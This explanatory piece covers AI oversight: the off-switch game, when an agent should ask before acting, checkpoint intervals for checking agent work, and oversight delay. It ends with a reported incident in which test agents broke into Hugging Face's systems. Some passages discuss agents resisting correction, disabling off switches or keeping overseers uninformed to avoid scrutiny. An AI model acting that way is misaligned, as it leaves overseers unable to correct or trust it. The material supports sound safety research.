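$$\frac{1 - 0.05}{0.02} = 47.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.02} \approx 0.05.$$

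The ratio starts at 1. The agent acts after three approvals in a row, which raise the ratio to 91, and refuses after two rejections in a row, which lower it to 0.016. If the first two reviewers disagree, it asks a third. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. A fixed panel of reviewers would put as much effort into obvious cases as into doubtful ones.

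For the same reason, the agent shouldn't value each review in isolation. If the first reviewer rejects the lamp claim, the chance that the claim is honest falls from 70 to 23 per cent. A second reviewer's approval would raise it to only 57 per cent, below the two thirds the agent needs before posting. On its own, the second review is therefore worthless, because neither answer would change the decision. But two approvals would raise the chance to 86 per cent. If the agent can get a third review after a favourable second, it is worth continuing as long as each review costs less than about 89 cents.

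All of this requires the reviewers to make their mistakes independently. If they misread the returns policy in the same way, as a fast and a slow model can, the second and third approvals add almost nothing.

### The off-switch game

The planner in the land problem waits for news, whereas the robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) waits for a person who can stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action has value $U$ to the person, who knows $U$, and switching off has value zero.

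If the person stops exactly those actions that would do harm, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

$$\Delta = \min\left\{E[U \mid U>0]\,\Pr(U>0),\ \ E[-U \mid U<0]\,\Pr(U<0)\right\}.$$

The robot's incentive to leave its off switch working can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also harm. With the lamp's figures, the incentive is the smaller of $7 and $6. This $6 is also the value of a perfect verdict and the land planner's option value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to the rule that free information never has a negative expected value.

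The theorem requires the person's decision to depend on $U$. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would sometimes act and sometimes be switched off, which on average can't be better than always taking the better of the two options. A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing from waiting either. It will still wait for a person who never errs, because it loses nothing by doing so, but it will avoid waiting for anyone who might err.

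Real people make mistakes, so the comparison with free information no longer holds. A decision-maker can ignore bad advice, but the robot has to obey once it has asked. In the lamp example, a free binding verdict is worth having only if six times the share of false claims it catches exceeds seven times the share of honest claims it blocks. A reviewer who tosses a coin catches half of the false claims and blocks half of the honest ones, so the shop loses an average of $0.50 per claim even if the verdict is instant.

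Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out the case of a person who is more likely to err when little is at stake. Suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$. The gain from waiting is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little doubt about where to go, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with safety, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

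*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the bell curve and the error model as typically unrealistic. It finds that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a narrower result that agrees with the original: if the person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building agents on models that don't represent uncertainty at all.

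### When the agent knows something too

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They found that an agent that always waits may do worse than one that sometimes acts without waiting, even if the person is perfectly rational and waiting carries no direct penalty.

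In one example, an agent helps a user delete files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only the user knows which. Another program writes the deletion code, which is equally likely to be legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Running code meant for the other version may fail harmlessly or crash the computer, and not running the code scores zero.

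| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. Agreeing has an average payoff of −1 for a user on version 1.0, who therefore refuses, and +2 for a user on version 2.0, who agrees. The average payoff across all four cases is 1.

The agent does better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. Running legacy code now yields +3 or −1, and asking about modern code yields 0 if the user refuses or +5 if the user agrees, for an average of 7/4 across the four cases. Legacy code does little damage at worst, so the possible gain from running it without asking outweighs the risk. A request also now tells the user that the code is modern.

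An agent could instead tell the user which code it has. The user would then refuse both mismatches, and always waiting would average (3 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an agent loses nothing by always deferring if it can communicate everything it has seen. Partly improving the user's information has less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions, showing the user the full version number instead of the first digit raised the best average from 1 to 4/3, but the agent achieved this by asking less often.

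Giving the user more information can make the result worse if the user doesn't take the agent's behaviour into account. An agent might then have a reason to keep the user less informed. An agent that rarely asks may therefore be coordinating well or avoiding scrutiny, and it is hard to tell which from the rate of asking alone. It is safer for the agent to attach what it knows to each request, so that the reviewer can judge using both the agent's information and their own.

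### When the verdict comes a round late

A warning is useful only if the reviewer treats it as one. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the floor operator can't see. The grasp is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a faulty shelf at 30 per cent, so she expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed.

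Asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator infers nothing from being asked, she will approve the grasp. The robot can anticipate this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she takes the question as a warning and stops the grasp. The robot doesn't know whether the operator cares about this hazard, but asking is worthwhile for the pair if the probability that she does exceeds 100/840, or about 12 per cent.

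There is a reason for an agent not to ask before every step. If it asks about every shelf, sound or faulty, the operator can't tell from a request whether that shelf has a problem.

Tong then considers an operator who responds one round late. In each round, she decides whether to oversee using what she believed before the robot asked. The question changes her belief only for the next round. The robot therefore pays for its first question and the dangerous grasp goes ahead anyway, but from the second round on the operator stops it. If a payoff one round later counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of a payoff now, the required chance that she cares rises from

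$$b^* = \frac{100}{840} \quad\text{to}\quad b^{**} = \frac{b^*}{\gamma}.$$

Asking is worthwhile only if the probability that the operator cares is above a threshold. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a one-round delay raises that threshold only from 12 to 13 per cent. A delay of $k$ rounds divides the original threshold by $\gamma^k$. The example gives an even chance that the operator cares, so asking would still be worthwhile at a delay of 13 rounds but not at 14.

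However, the formula compares asking in every round with never asking, and it assumes that the same risky grasp keeps coming up. A verdict that comes a round late is valuable because it prevents later accidents. It can't prevent the harm if the first falling stack injures someone, or if the agent has already sent its only bank transfer.

The operator could also learn by watching what happens, without being asked. Each grasp on a faulty shelf has a 90 per cent chance of causing an accident that a sound shelf never causes, so she would discover a fault almost at once, but only through an accident. When the outcomes are less clear, Tong uses a bound like those from Wald's theory. The expected number of rounds is at least the change needed in the operator's log-odds, divided by the average evidence per round. Raising her estimate of a fault from 10 per cent to the 34 per cent at which she would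 step in takes a change of about 1.5 in log-odds. If each round adds 0.1, she will need at least 15 rounds on average.

### Inaction can also be irreversible

The land model and the off-switch game both have a safe fallback, since the valley stays as it is and the robot that switches off scores zero. But pollution builds up while a government studies it. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* models a government that can't recover what it spends on a policy, which is a reason to act later, and can't reverse environmental damage, which is a reason to act sooner. Uncertainty and irreversibility alone therefore don't determine whether to act sooner or later.

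The shop's agent faces the same problem if it notices a staff account downloading customer records at night. If it locks the account, it may stop a thief or lock out a colleague preparing an urgent report. If it waits for the security manager, a thief may finish copying the records. Suppose the odds and payoffs are the same as for the lamp, and waiting causes damage $D$ whenever locking the account is the right decision. The expected cost of delay is then $0.7D$, so even a perfect verdict isn't worth waiting for once $D$ exceeds about $8.60.

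This objection doesn't always justify acting, because it depends on the size of $D$, which someone has to estimate. There may also be a better option than locking the account or leaving it alone. The agent could pause the download for ten minutes, which the shop can easily undo, and ask the manager in the meantime. The comparison should always cover the realistic consequences of each option, including doing nothing. Garber and colleagues' model allows for this by letting the payoff from not acting vary with the circumstances.

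### When the agent misjudges the stakes

An agent that applies the waiting rule without help has to supply both the odds and the payoffs. Suppose the evidence supports only 70 per cent confidence that the lamp claim is honest, but the agent is 95 per cent sure. It will value a perfect verdict at $1 instead of $6. If the delay costs $3, it will post the lamp straight away, and the shop will lose an average of $3 per claim compared with waiting. An agent that gets the odds right but thinks a false claim costs $5 instead of $20 will value the verdict at $1.50 and also post the lamp when it should wait.

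These mistakes are especially hard to catch because the error that makes an action bad can also make the agent skip the check. An agent that has misread the refund policy may be confident that the refund is right and that nobody needs to review it.

Theoretical objections to the off-switch result support the same conclusion. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled will see human intervention as interference. It also cites work by Carey showing that an agent with wrong assumptions about people's rationality or values can resist correction even within a framework meant to make it defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult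 that source and then decide for itself.

Making the agent more uncertain is only a partial solution. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but also less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and adding more reduced its usefulness more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. A developer who knows that an agent is overconfident should correct its estimates where possible. But the developer may not know, so someone other than the agent should set at least some of the stakes, or name some actions for which the agent must always wait.

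### Playing, asking, trusting and overseeing

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) divides the decision between the agent and the person. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action. A control layer added to the agent then chooses whether to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, while the person simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
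|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Person can replace it or shut the agent down |

Overman and Bayati model an agent that can either act alone or ask, and the person can't stop it if it acts alone. They chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical and safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. They want to know when an agent that benefits from acting alone can be relied on not to harm the person by doing so.

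They prove that it can under two conditions. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*: whenever either player changes strategy alone, that player's expected value changes by exactly as much as a single shared quantity does. The person's value is then the shared quantity plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's strategy. The second condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking. This assumption would fail for a reviewer who benefits directly from each request, for instance because the shop pays per review.

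If both conditions hold, the shared quantity doesn't fall when the agent benefits from switching from asking to playing. The person's remainder doesn't fall either, so the person can't end up worse off.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. Overman and Bayati subtract from that reward a large penalty for any unsafe action that goes ahead, and a small amount for each request and each act of oversight. The guarantee then follows almost automatically, as they acknowledge, because anything that raises one player's value raises the other's. People set the penalty and list the unsafe actions, so the agent doesn't have to judge the stakes itself. But an action missing from the list carries no penalty, however much harm it does.

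When the players share a reward, there is a joint strategy that uses the least oversight of any safe strategy, so neither player alone can reduce oversight without making the strategy unsafe. This holds only if a safe strategy exists, and there may be none if the person can't recognise a dangerous action or replace it with a safe one.

The guarantee weakens when the players' rewards differ. If each player's reward departs from a common one by at most $\kappa$ per step, an agent that gains by playing can leave the person worse off by up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the bound is 40. In Overman and Bayati's grid experiment, the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 50 for stepping into lava. In the worst case, a per-step departure no larger than the penalty for one request could therefore allow a loss almost as large as that from the accident the system is meant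 to prevent.

In that experiment, an agent had learned an efficient route across a 10 × 12 grid before the researchers placed lava at three points along it. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know where the goal was, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. Both learned by trial and error. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the share of steps with intervention fell from about 50 to 28 per cent. The simulated person needed to be better than the agent only at recognising one kind of danger.

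Overman and Bayati then trained two language models of about 30 billion parameters on 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock or placing a trade without being told the amount. The models learned to ask and oversee mainly at the risky steps, and safety violations fell. But a language model played the human overseer, and the simulation guaranteed a safe outcome whenever the agent asked and the overseer stepped in. The test therefore shows that two models can learn when to use a reliable reviewer, but not how well they would do with a reviewer who misses a fifth of the bad actions.

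## How many steps to take between checks

A reviewer who approves every step of a long task may spend more time on it than the agent does. Letting the agent take several steps and then checking them together saves review time, but the agent may build on an early mistake before anyone notices it and then have more work to redo.

Suppose the shop's agent reconciles the stock ledger at the end of each month. The job takes 100 steps, and each step starts from the previous step's balance, so one wrong figure makes every later figure wrong. Each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, and a check takes as long as four steps. If staff check only at the end, there is a 63 per cent chance that the ledger is wrong and the agent has to start again. If they check after every step, the agent never has to redo more than one step, but the checks take four times as long as the work.

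### The checkpoint law

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the amount of work required at any check interval between these extremes. Let $n$ be the number of steps in the task, $e$ the error rate per step, $c$ the work required for one check, measured in steps, and $k$ the number of steps between checks.

The agent takes $k$ steps and someone checks them, which costs $k + c$. The work passes if all $k$ steps were right, which has probability $(1-e)^k$. Otherwise the agent rolls back to the last verified state and repeats the whole stretch. On average it needs $(1-e)^{-k}$ attempts per stretch, and the task has $n/k$ stretches, so the expected cost is

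$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(k + c)\,(1-e)^{-k}.$$

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the check never makes a mistake and that $k$ divides $n$ evenly. For the ledger, it gives these costs:

| Steps between checks | Chance that a stretch has no error | Expected cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 505 |
| 5 | 95% | 189 |
| 10 | 90% | 155 |
| 20 | 82% | 147 |
| 50 | 61% | 179 |
| 100 | 37% | 284 |

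Checking adds $c/k$ to the cost of each step, which falls as the interval grows. Redoing work adds about $ek$, which rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, so when $e$ and $ce$ are both small, the best interval is

$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{c}{e}} = \sqrt{\frac{4}{0.01}} = 20.$$

The exact solution, with $\beta = -\ln(1-e)$, is

$$k^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{c^2 + 4c/\beta} - c\right),$$

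which is 18 for the ledger.

A rough estimate of the error rate is often good enough, because the best interval only halves when the error rate quadruples, and the cost changes slowly near its minimum. Checking the ledger every 10 steps costs about 6 per cent more than checking at the best interval.

The square-root law depends on part of the effort of each check being fixed. Whoever checks the ledger has to open it and recall the stocktaking rules, however few lines there are to read. If the effort were proportional to the number of steps, longer intervals would save nothing, and Zhao and colleagues show that the best interval would be one step. If a check takes a fixed effort $v$ plus $\eta$ for each step it covers, the law still holds with $c$ replaced by $v/(1+\eta)$. For example, if the fixed effort is equivalent to four steps and each step read adds the equivalent of one more, $c$ becomes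 2 and the best interval falls from about 20 steps to about 14.

### Young's rule for saving a computer's work

The square root comes from a rule for computers that crash. A random failure could force a long job to restart from the beginning, so it was already standard practice, according to the abstract of Young's 1974 paper, to save the job's state periodically and restart from the last save. In that paper, *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, John Young of the Martin Marietta Corporation worked out how often to save. If saving takes time $C$ and failures come on average every $\mu$ hours, the best amount of work between saves is about

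$$\sqrt{2C\mu}.$$

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that researchers and practitioners have used this rule for fifty years. For the ledger, with an error every hundred steps on average, it gives $\sqrt{2 \times 4 \times 100} \approx 28$ steps instead of 20. The results differ because a crash is noticed immediately and so wastes half an interval on average, while a wrong figure in the ledger goes unnoticed until the next check, and the agent then has to redo the whole interval. Zhao and colleagues' law follows later research on such silent errors.

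Some errors come to light only after a delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) proves that Young's interval is still approximately right for these errors, because the delay wastes roughly the same amount of work whatever the interval. Earlier researchers had wrongly concluded that the average delay should be added to $\mu$, which would mean saving less often. The proof assumes that the system has unlimited room for saved states and can tell which is the last good one. If an agent keeps only its latest save, that save may already contain the error.

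### A test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested their law on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier reasoning model. The model worked through chains of 16 calculations, each time multiplying the previous result by one number, adding another and keeping the last 16 digits. It got about 4.9 per cent of steps wrong in calibration runs. At that rate, 45 per cent of unchecked chains should be correct, and 51 out of 100 were.

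A program then checked the work without error, and the researchers set the price of a check at 1, 4 or 16 steps. They fixed their forecasts before running new chains. The forecast and measured best intervals were the same at every price:

| Price of a check | $\sqrt{c/e}$ | Exact $k^*$ | Best interval, forecast and measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 16 | 18.1 | 11.6 | 16 |

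The only intervals that divide 16 steps evenly are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. When each check counts as 16 steps, the law's predicted totals for checking every 8 steps and every 16 steps differ by at most half a per cent, so the matching interval there is weaker evidence than it looks. The match between predicted and measured totals is more convincing. When each check counted as one step and came every four steps, the predicted total was 24.4 steps and the measured total was 24.2.

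A further test used a rule fixed in advance to choose between several policies, including leaving the work unchecked, sampling each step several times, checking every step, and checking whole stretches of steps. The rule selected a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy used the fewest resources of those that met the target of 90 per cent success, and only one chain failed.

Checking was unusually easy because the numbers in each calculation were known in advance, so a program could combine a stretch of steps into one formula and compare the answers. A stock ledger may have no such shortcut. The law also assumes a constant error rate, but the model's rate varied sharply within a chain. Zhao and colleagues show that this variation matters less if the rate stays between known limits, even after a rollback, because the expected cost then lies between the law's values at those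 limits.

### When a person does the checking

When a person finds a mistake, the agent may not have to redo every step since the last check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants usually first *confirmed* whether the final result was right. If it wasn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then *corrected* it by telling the agent what to do instead, and waited while the agent *redid* the work from that step on. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end.

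Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a method for scheduling checks. Let $V(i)$ be the least expected time still to be spent on checking and repairs once the person has verified the first $i$ steps, and suppose the next check comes after step $j$. Confirming takes $t_c$ seconds. If everything is right, the task continues from step $j$. If the first error is at step $m$, the person inspects $m - i$ steps at $t_d$ seconds each, the agent redoes $j - m + 1$ steps at $t_r$ seconds each, and the last verified step is now $m - 1$. With $P$ for the probability that all the steps are right and $Q_m$ for the probability that the first error is at step $m$,

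$$V(i) = \min_{j > i}\left[t_c + P\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_m\big((m-i)\,t_d + (j-m+1)\,t_r + V(m-1)\big)\right].$$

The calculation leaves out the time the person spends explaining a correction, because they have to explain it no matter when they find the error. It is a *dynamic program* that starts at the end of the task and works backwards, storing the best next check for each starting point. Each step can have its own accuracy, so the checks don't have to be evenly spaced. In a simulated 16-step task with four unreliable steps near the middle, the method placed checks closer together there.

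The researchers then compared this schedule with a single check at the end. They had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the assumed accuracy was between 87.5 and 93 per cent per step. With intermediate checks, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, a reduction of 13.54 per cent. Thirty-nine participants (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred to check at the end.

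Intermediate checks saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38 per cent less time, since people had fewer steps to think about. Checks therefore take longer as the interval grows, which favours somewhat shorter intervals than if every check took the same time.

The 13.54 per cent probably overstates the average saving for an agent with these accuracies. Every trial contained an error, whereas about a third of real runs would contain none, and in those the extra checks only add time. The experiment also didn't compare the schedule with other ways of placing intermediate checks. Zhou and colleagues did this in simulation and found that their schedule was only slightly better than random placement at the best frequency. For tasks with fairly uniform steps, most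 of the gain seems to come from using about the right number of checks.

More accurate agents need fewer checks. In a 16-step image-editing task where confirming takes ten seconds, inspecting a step takes three and redoing one takes ten, the program places a check after nearly every step when step accuracy is 70 per cent or lower. The number of checks begins to drop rapidly above 80 per cent, and only the final check remains at 99 per cent.

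Zhao and colleagues' law leads to a similar schedule for an unreliable agent, but to a check about every nine or ten steps for one that is 99 per cent reliable. One reason for the difference is that a person who finds the first wrong step can keep the correct work before it, so finding an error late wastes less work. In a task of only 16 steps, the two schedules also perform almost equally well under the law.

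The accuracy figure used in these calculations should come from the agent's record on similar work. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate from benchmarks and updating it after each success or failure. People's impressions can be a poor guide. Participants expected the shopping task to need few checks because it seemed simple, but the agent often failed at it.

### Counting harm as well as time

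Both models count only time. This is enough if the agent works on a copy of the ledger, because rollback then removes the mistake completely. But suppose the agent also places an order with a supplier after each step. Once one figure is wrong, the later orders may be wrong too, and redoing the ledger won't recover the money. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may permanently delete a file or email the wrong person. They suggest extending the redo time to include other losses, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

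Neither paper works out how harm changes the best interval. The following extension of the checkpoint law is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose every step after an error, up to the next check, does irreversible harm worth $h$ steps of work. When $e$ is small, a stretch of $k$ steps contains an error with probability of about $ek$. On average the error comes halfway through, so about $k/2$ harmful steps follow it. The expected harm is therefore $ek \times hk/2$ per stretch, or $ehk/2$ per step. Adding this to the costs of checking and redoing gives an overhead per step of about

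$$\frac{c}{k} + ek + \frac{ehk}{2} = \frac{c}{k} + e\left(1 + \frac{h}{2}\right)k,$$

which is lowest at

$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{c}{e\,(1 + h/2)}}.$$

With $c = 4$ and $e = 0.01$, the best interval is 20 steps if errors do no lasting harm. If a step costs the shop ten cents and each wrong order loses $3, then $h = 30$ and the approximation gives a best interval of five steps. The full law also gives five when it includes the harm. With this harm counted, the whole ledger would take the equivalent of 475 steps if checked every 20 steps, compared with 252 if checked every five.

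The shop could avoid the shorter interval by holding back each order until the stretch of steps that produced it has passed its check. The orders would then be provisional, $h$ would be zero and the agent could work 20 steps at a time. This makes sense if the supplier doesn't mind receiving the orders in batches.

The extension leaves out the harm done by the wrong step itself. The agent makes about one error per hundred steps however often someone checks, and a later check can only limit the harm that follows. If a single transfer could empty the shop's account, even an interval of one step is too long, and someone has to approve the transfer before the agent makes it. The calculation also assumes that every step after an error does the same harm. If one step in the ledger is much more dangerous than the rest, the check should come just before it, regardless of the regular schedule.

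### Checks that make mistakes

A check that sometimes approves bad work leaves errors in the state that the agent treats as verified. Suppose the agent's work is checked after each step, and the agent retries until the step passes. As with the reviewer of the lamp claims, let $m$ be the share of wrong steps that a check misses and $f$ the share of right steps that it rejects. If a step must pass $t$ checks and the checks make their mistakes independently, Zhao and colleagues show that the probability that an accepted step is wrong is

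$$q_t = \frac{e\,m^t}{e\,m^t + (1-e)(1-f)^t}.$$

The numerator is the chance that an attempt is wrong and passes every check, and the denominator is the chance that any attempt passes. Each additional check multiplies the odds of an accepted error by $m/(1-f)$, so it reduces errors only if a wrong step is less likely to pass than a right one.

This example assumes a step error rate of 5 per cent and a check that misses a fifth of wrong steps and rejects a tenth of right ones. The checker in the last column of the table has the same average miss rate, but it always approves the same fifth of wrong steps and always catches the rest. It still rejects right steps at random.

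| Checks per step | Accepted steps that are wrong, independent mistakes | Chance of an error in 100 steps, independent mistakes | Accepted steps that are wrong, same misses every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 99% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 69% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 23% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 6% | 1.4% |

If a check misses the same wrong steps every time, repeating it makes the results slightly worse, because those steps keep passing while each extra check rejects more of the right ones. If it also rejected the same right steps every time, repeating it would change nothing. Reviewers who all misread the returns policy in the same way, as in the lamp example, miss the same wrong steps.

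Zhao and colleagues found that their model-based checker accepted answers the model had got wrong at a different rate from answers the researchers had corrupted on purpose. A developer who tests a checker only on planted errors may therefore misjudge how often it misses real ones.

Combining a quick check with a thorough one can be better than repeating the quick one. Zhao and colleagues calculate an example with 1,020 steps and a step error rate of 5 per cent. A quick check takes a fifth as much work as a step, misses 1 per cent of wrong steps and rejects 5 per cent of right ones. A thorough check never makes a mistake but takes as much work as two steps. Using only the thorough check, about every five steps, takes 1.81 times as much work as running the steps unchecked. Running the quick check twice on every step takes 1.63 times as much and leaves up to a 5 per cent chance of a wrong result.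 Running it once on every step and adding the thorough check every 51 steps takes 1.41 times as much, and the final result is always right.

The thorough check can be this rare because the quick check removes nearly all the errors in between. At the shop, a program could confirm after each step that the ledger adds up, while a member of staff compares the ledger with the stock on the shelves much less often. But if the program misses more errors than the staff expect, 51 steps between thorough checks will be too many.

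### Do agents that check more make fewer errors?

Agents can also do some checking themselves. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed 106 agents built on nine language models. Each agent worked through the same 20 data-analysis tasks in the same order and kept a notebook from one task to the next. In this study, checking meant looking at the data before choosing how to analyse it, for instance to see whether the body-mass figures were in valid units. Since that is different from reviewing a finished answer, the study doesn't test the kind of check in the checkpoint law.

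The agents checked on 76 per cent of the 2,120 tasks and gave a wrong or missing answer on 30 per cent. Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks did better on the next one. Adjusted for the underlying model and the task, the odds of a wrong or missing answer were 0.82 times as high for each standard deviation of extra checking (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 0.98). That would lower a 30 per cent error rate to about 26 per cent.

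This doesn't establish that checking caused the improvement. The agents decided whether to check, so something else may have made some of them both more thorough and more accurate. For example, an agent that happened to write good notes on an early task might check more often afterwards and also make better use of what it found. Adjusting for the model wouldn't remove that difference, because agents built on the same model keep separate notebooks. Jiang and Colditz acknowledge that they can't rule out such unmeasured causes. Even if the whole association were causal, they estimate that only about 7 per cent of the wrong or missing answers would disappear if every agent checked as often as the top quarter did (confidence interval 0 to 14 per cent).

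Agents checked on 83 per cent of the first ten tasks and 68 per cent of the last ten, while wrong or missing answers fell from 31 to 29 per cent. These trends don't settle the question either, because the later tasks may have been easier or the agents may have learned from earlier ones.

Jiang and Colditz observed the agents rather than instructing them, because an agent that follows an instruction shows obedience rather than its own habits. But a developer deciding whether to add such an instruction needs to know its effect. Researchers could measure this by giving the instruction to a randomly chosen half of the agents and comparing the two halves' error rates.

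## How late oversight signals arrive and what they show

A verdict on a step may arrive seconds or months later, and even a quick verdict may be weak evidence of whether the step was right. The checkpoint law, however, assumes that a check takes a known amount of work and then produces a verdict.

### Four points at which oversight can act

Suppose the shop's agent misreads the refund policy and starts refunding delivery charges that the shop should keep. Someone can catch the mistake at four points.

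| Kind of oversight | At the shop | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the step | Staff approve each refund before it goes out | The first wrong refund |
| Live monitoring | An alarm sounds when refunds are unusually high, and staff pause the agent | The rest of the day's wrong refunds |
| Review afterwards | Staff read the log at 5 p.m. | The next day's wrong refunds |
| Discovery through consequences | The accountant finds money missing at the end of the month | The next month's wrong refunds |

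*The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, similarly divides oversight into steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. A user can steer an agent by approving its steps or by limiting its task and permissions before it starts. When other kinds of oversight fail, people discover mistakes through their consequences, though nobody plans to find them that way.

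Of the four, only approval makes the agent wait. Monitoring after the fact avoids that delay, but it may find a problem only after it has caused harm.

### Noticing, judging and stopping

Oversight delay has three parts. Someone or something has to notice that an action may be wrong, someone has to judge whether it is, and someone has to stop the agent:

$$D = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{judge}} + T_{\text{stop}}.$$

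Suppose a program adds up the shop's refunds once an hour, so a new fault goes unnoticed for 30 minutes on average. An employee then takes ten minutes to work out what is wrong and one minute to pause the agent. The total delay averages 41 minutes, long enough for about four wrong refunds at a rate of one every ten minutes. Running the program every ten minutes would cut the delay by 25 minutes, while a faster pause button would cut it by less than one.

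The total delay is at least as long as the longest of its three parts, and at most three times as long. It therefore makes sense to find the longest part before trying to shorten any of them.

An alarm that misses some faults adds a much longer delay. If the program catches nine faults in ten and the accountant finds the tenth after 15 days, the average delay is

$$0.9 \times 41 \text{ minutes} + 0.1 \times 15 \text{ days} \approx 1.5 \text{ days},$$

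even though most faults last 41 minutes. Doubling the speed of the alarm would barely change this average, but halving the share of faults it misses would nearly halve it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report gives the following dates.

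| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about earlier activity by agents in the same kind of test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Another alert. Staff take a compromised internal system offline. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
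| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI, which staff do not yet connect with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own agents, informs Hugging Face and starts containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining copies of the main model involved and its relatives. |

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the intrusion to notice something and another day to work out what it was. It stopped the tests soon after, but didn't finish shutting down every copy of the models until 29 July. Noticing was the longest part of the delay before OpenAI first acted, and by then the intrusion had been over for a week.

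Hugging Face noticed much sooner. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies' teams connected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the end of the attack two days after Hugging Face detected it. Hugging Face, the organisation harmed, therefore supplied the signal that OpenAI's monitoring should have given.

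Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also date the start of the attack to 11 July. They found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they don't know why so many ended then. Some agents may have stopped for reasons unrelated to oversight. They did not investigate OpenAI's response, so the dates of its alerts come from OpenAI's own account.

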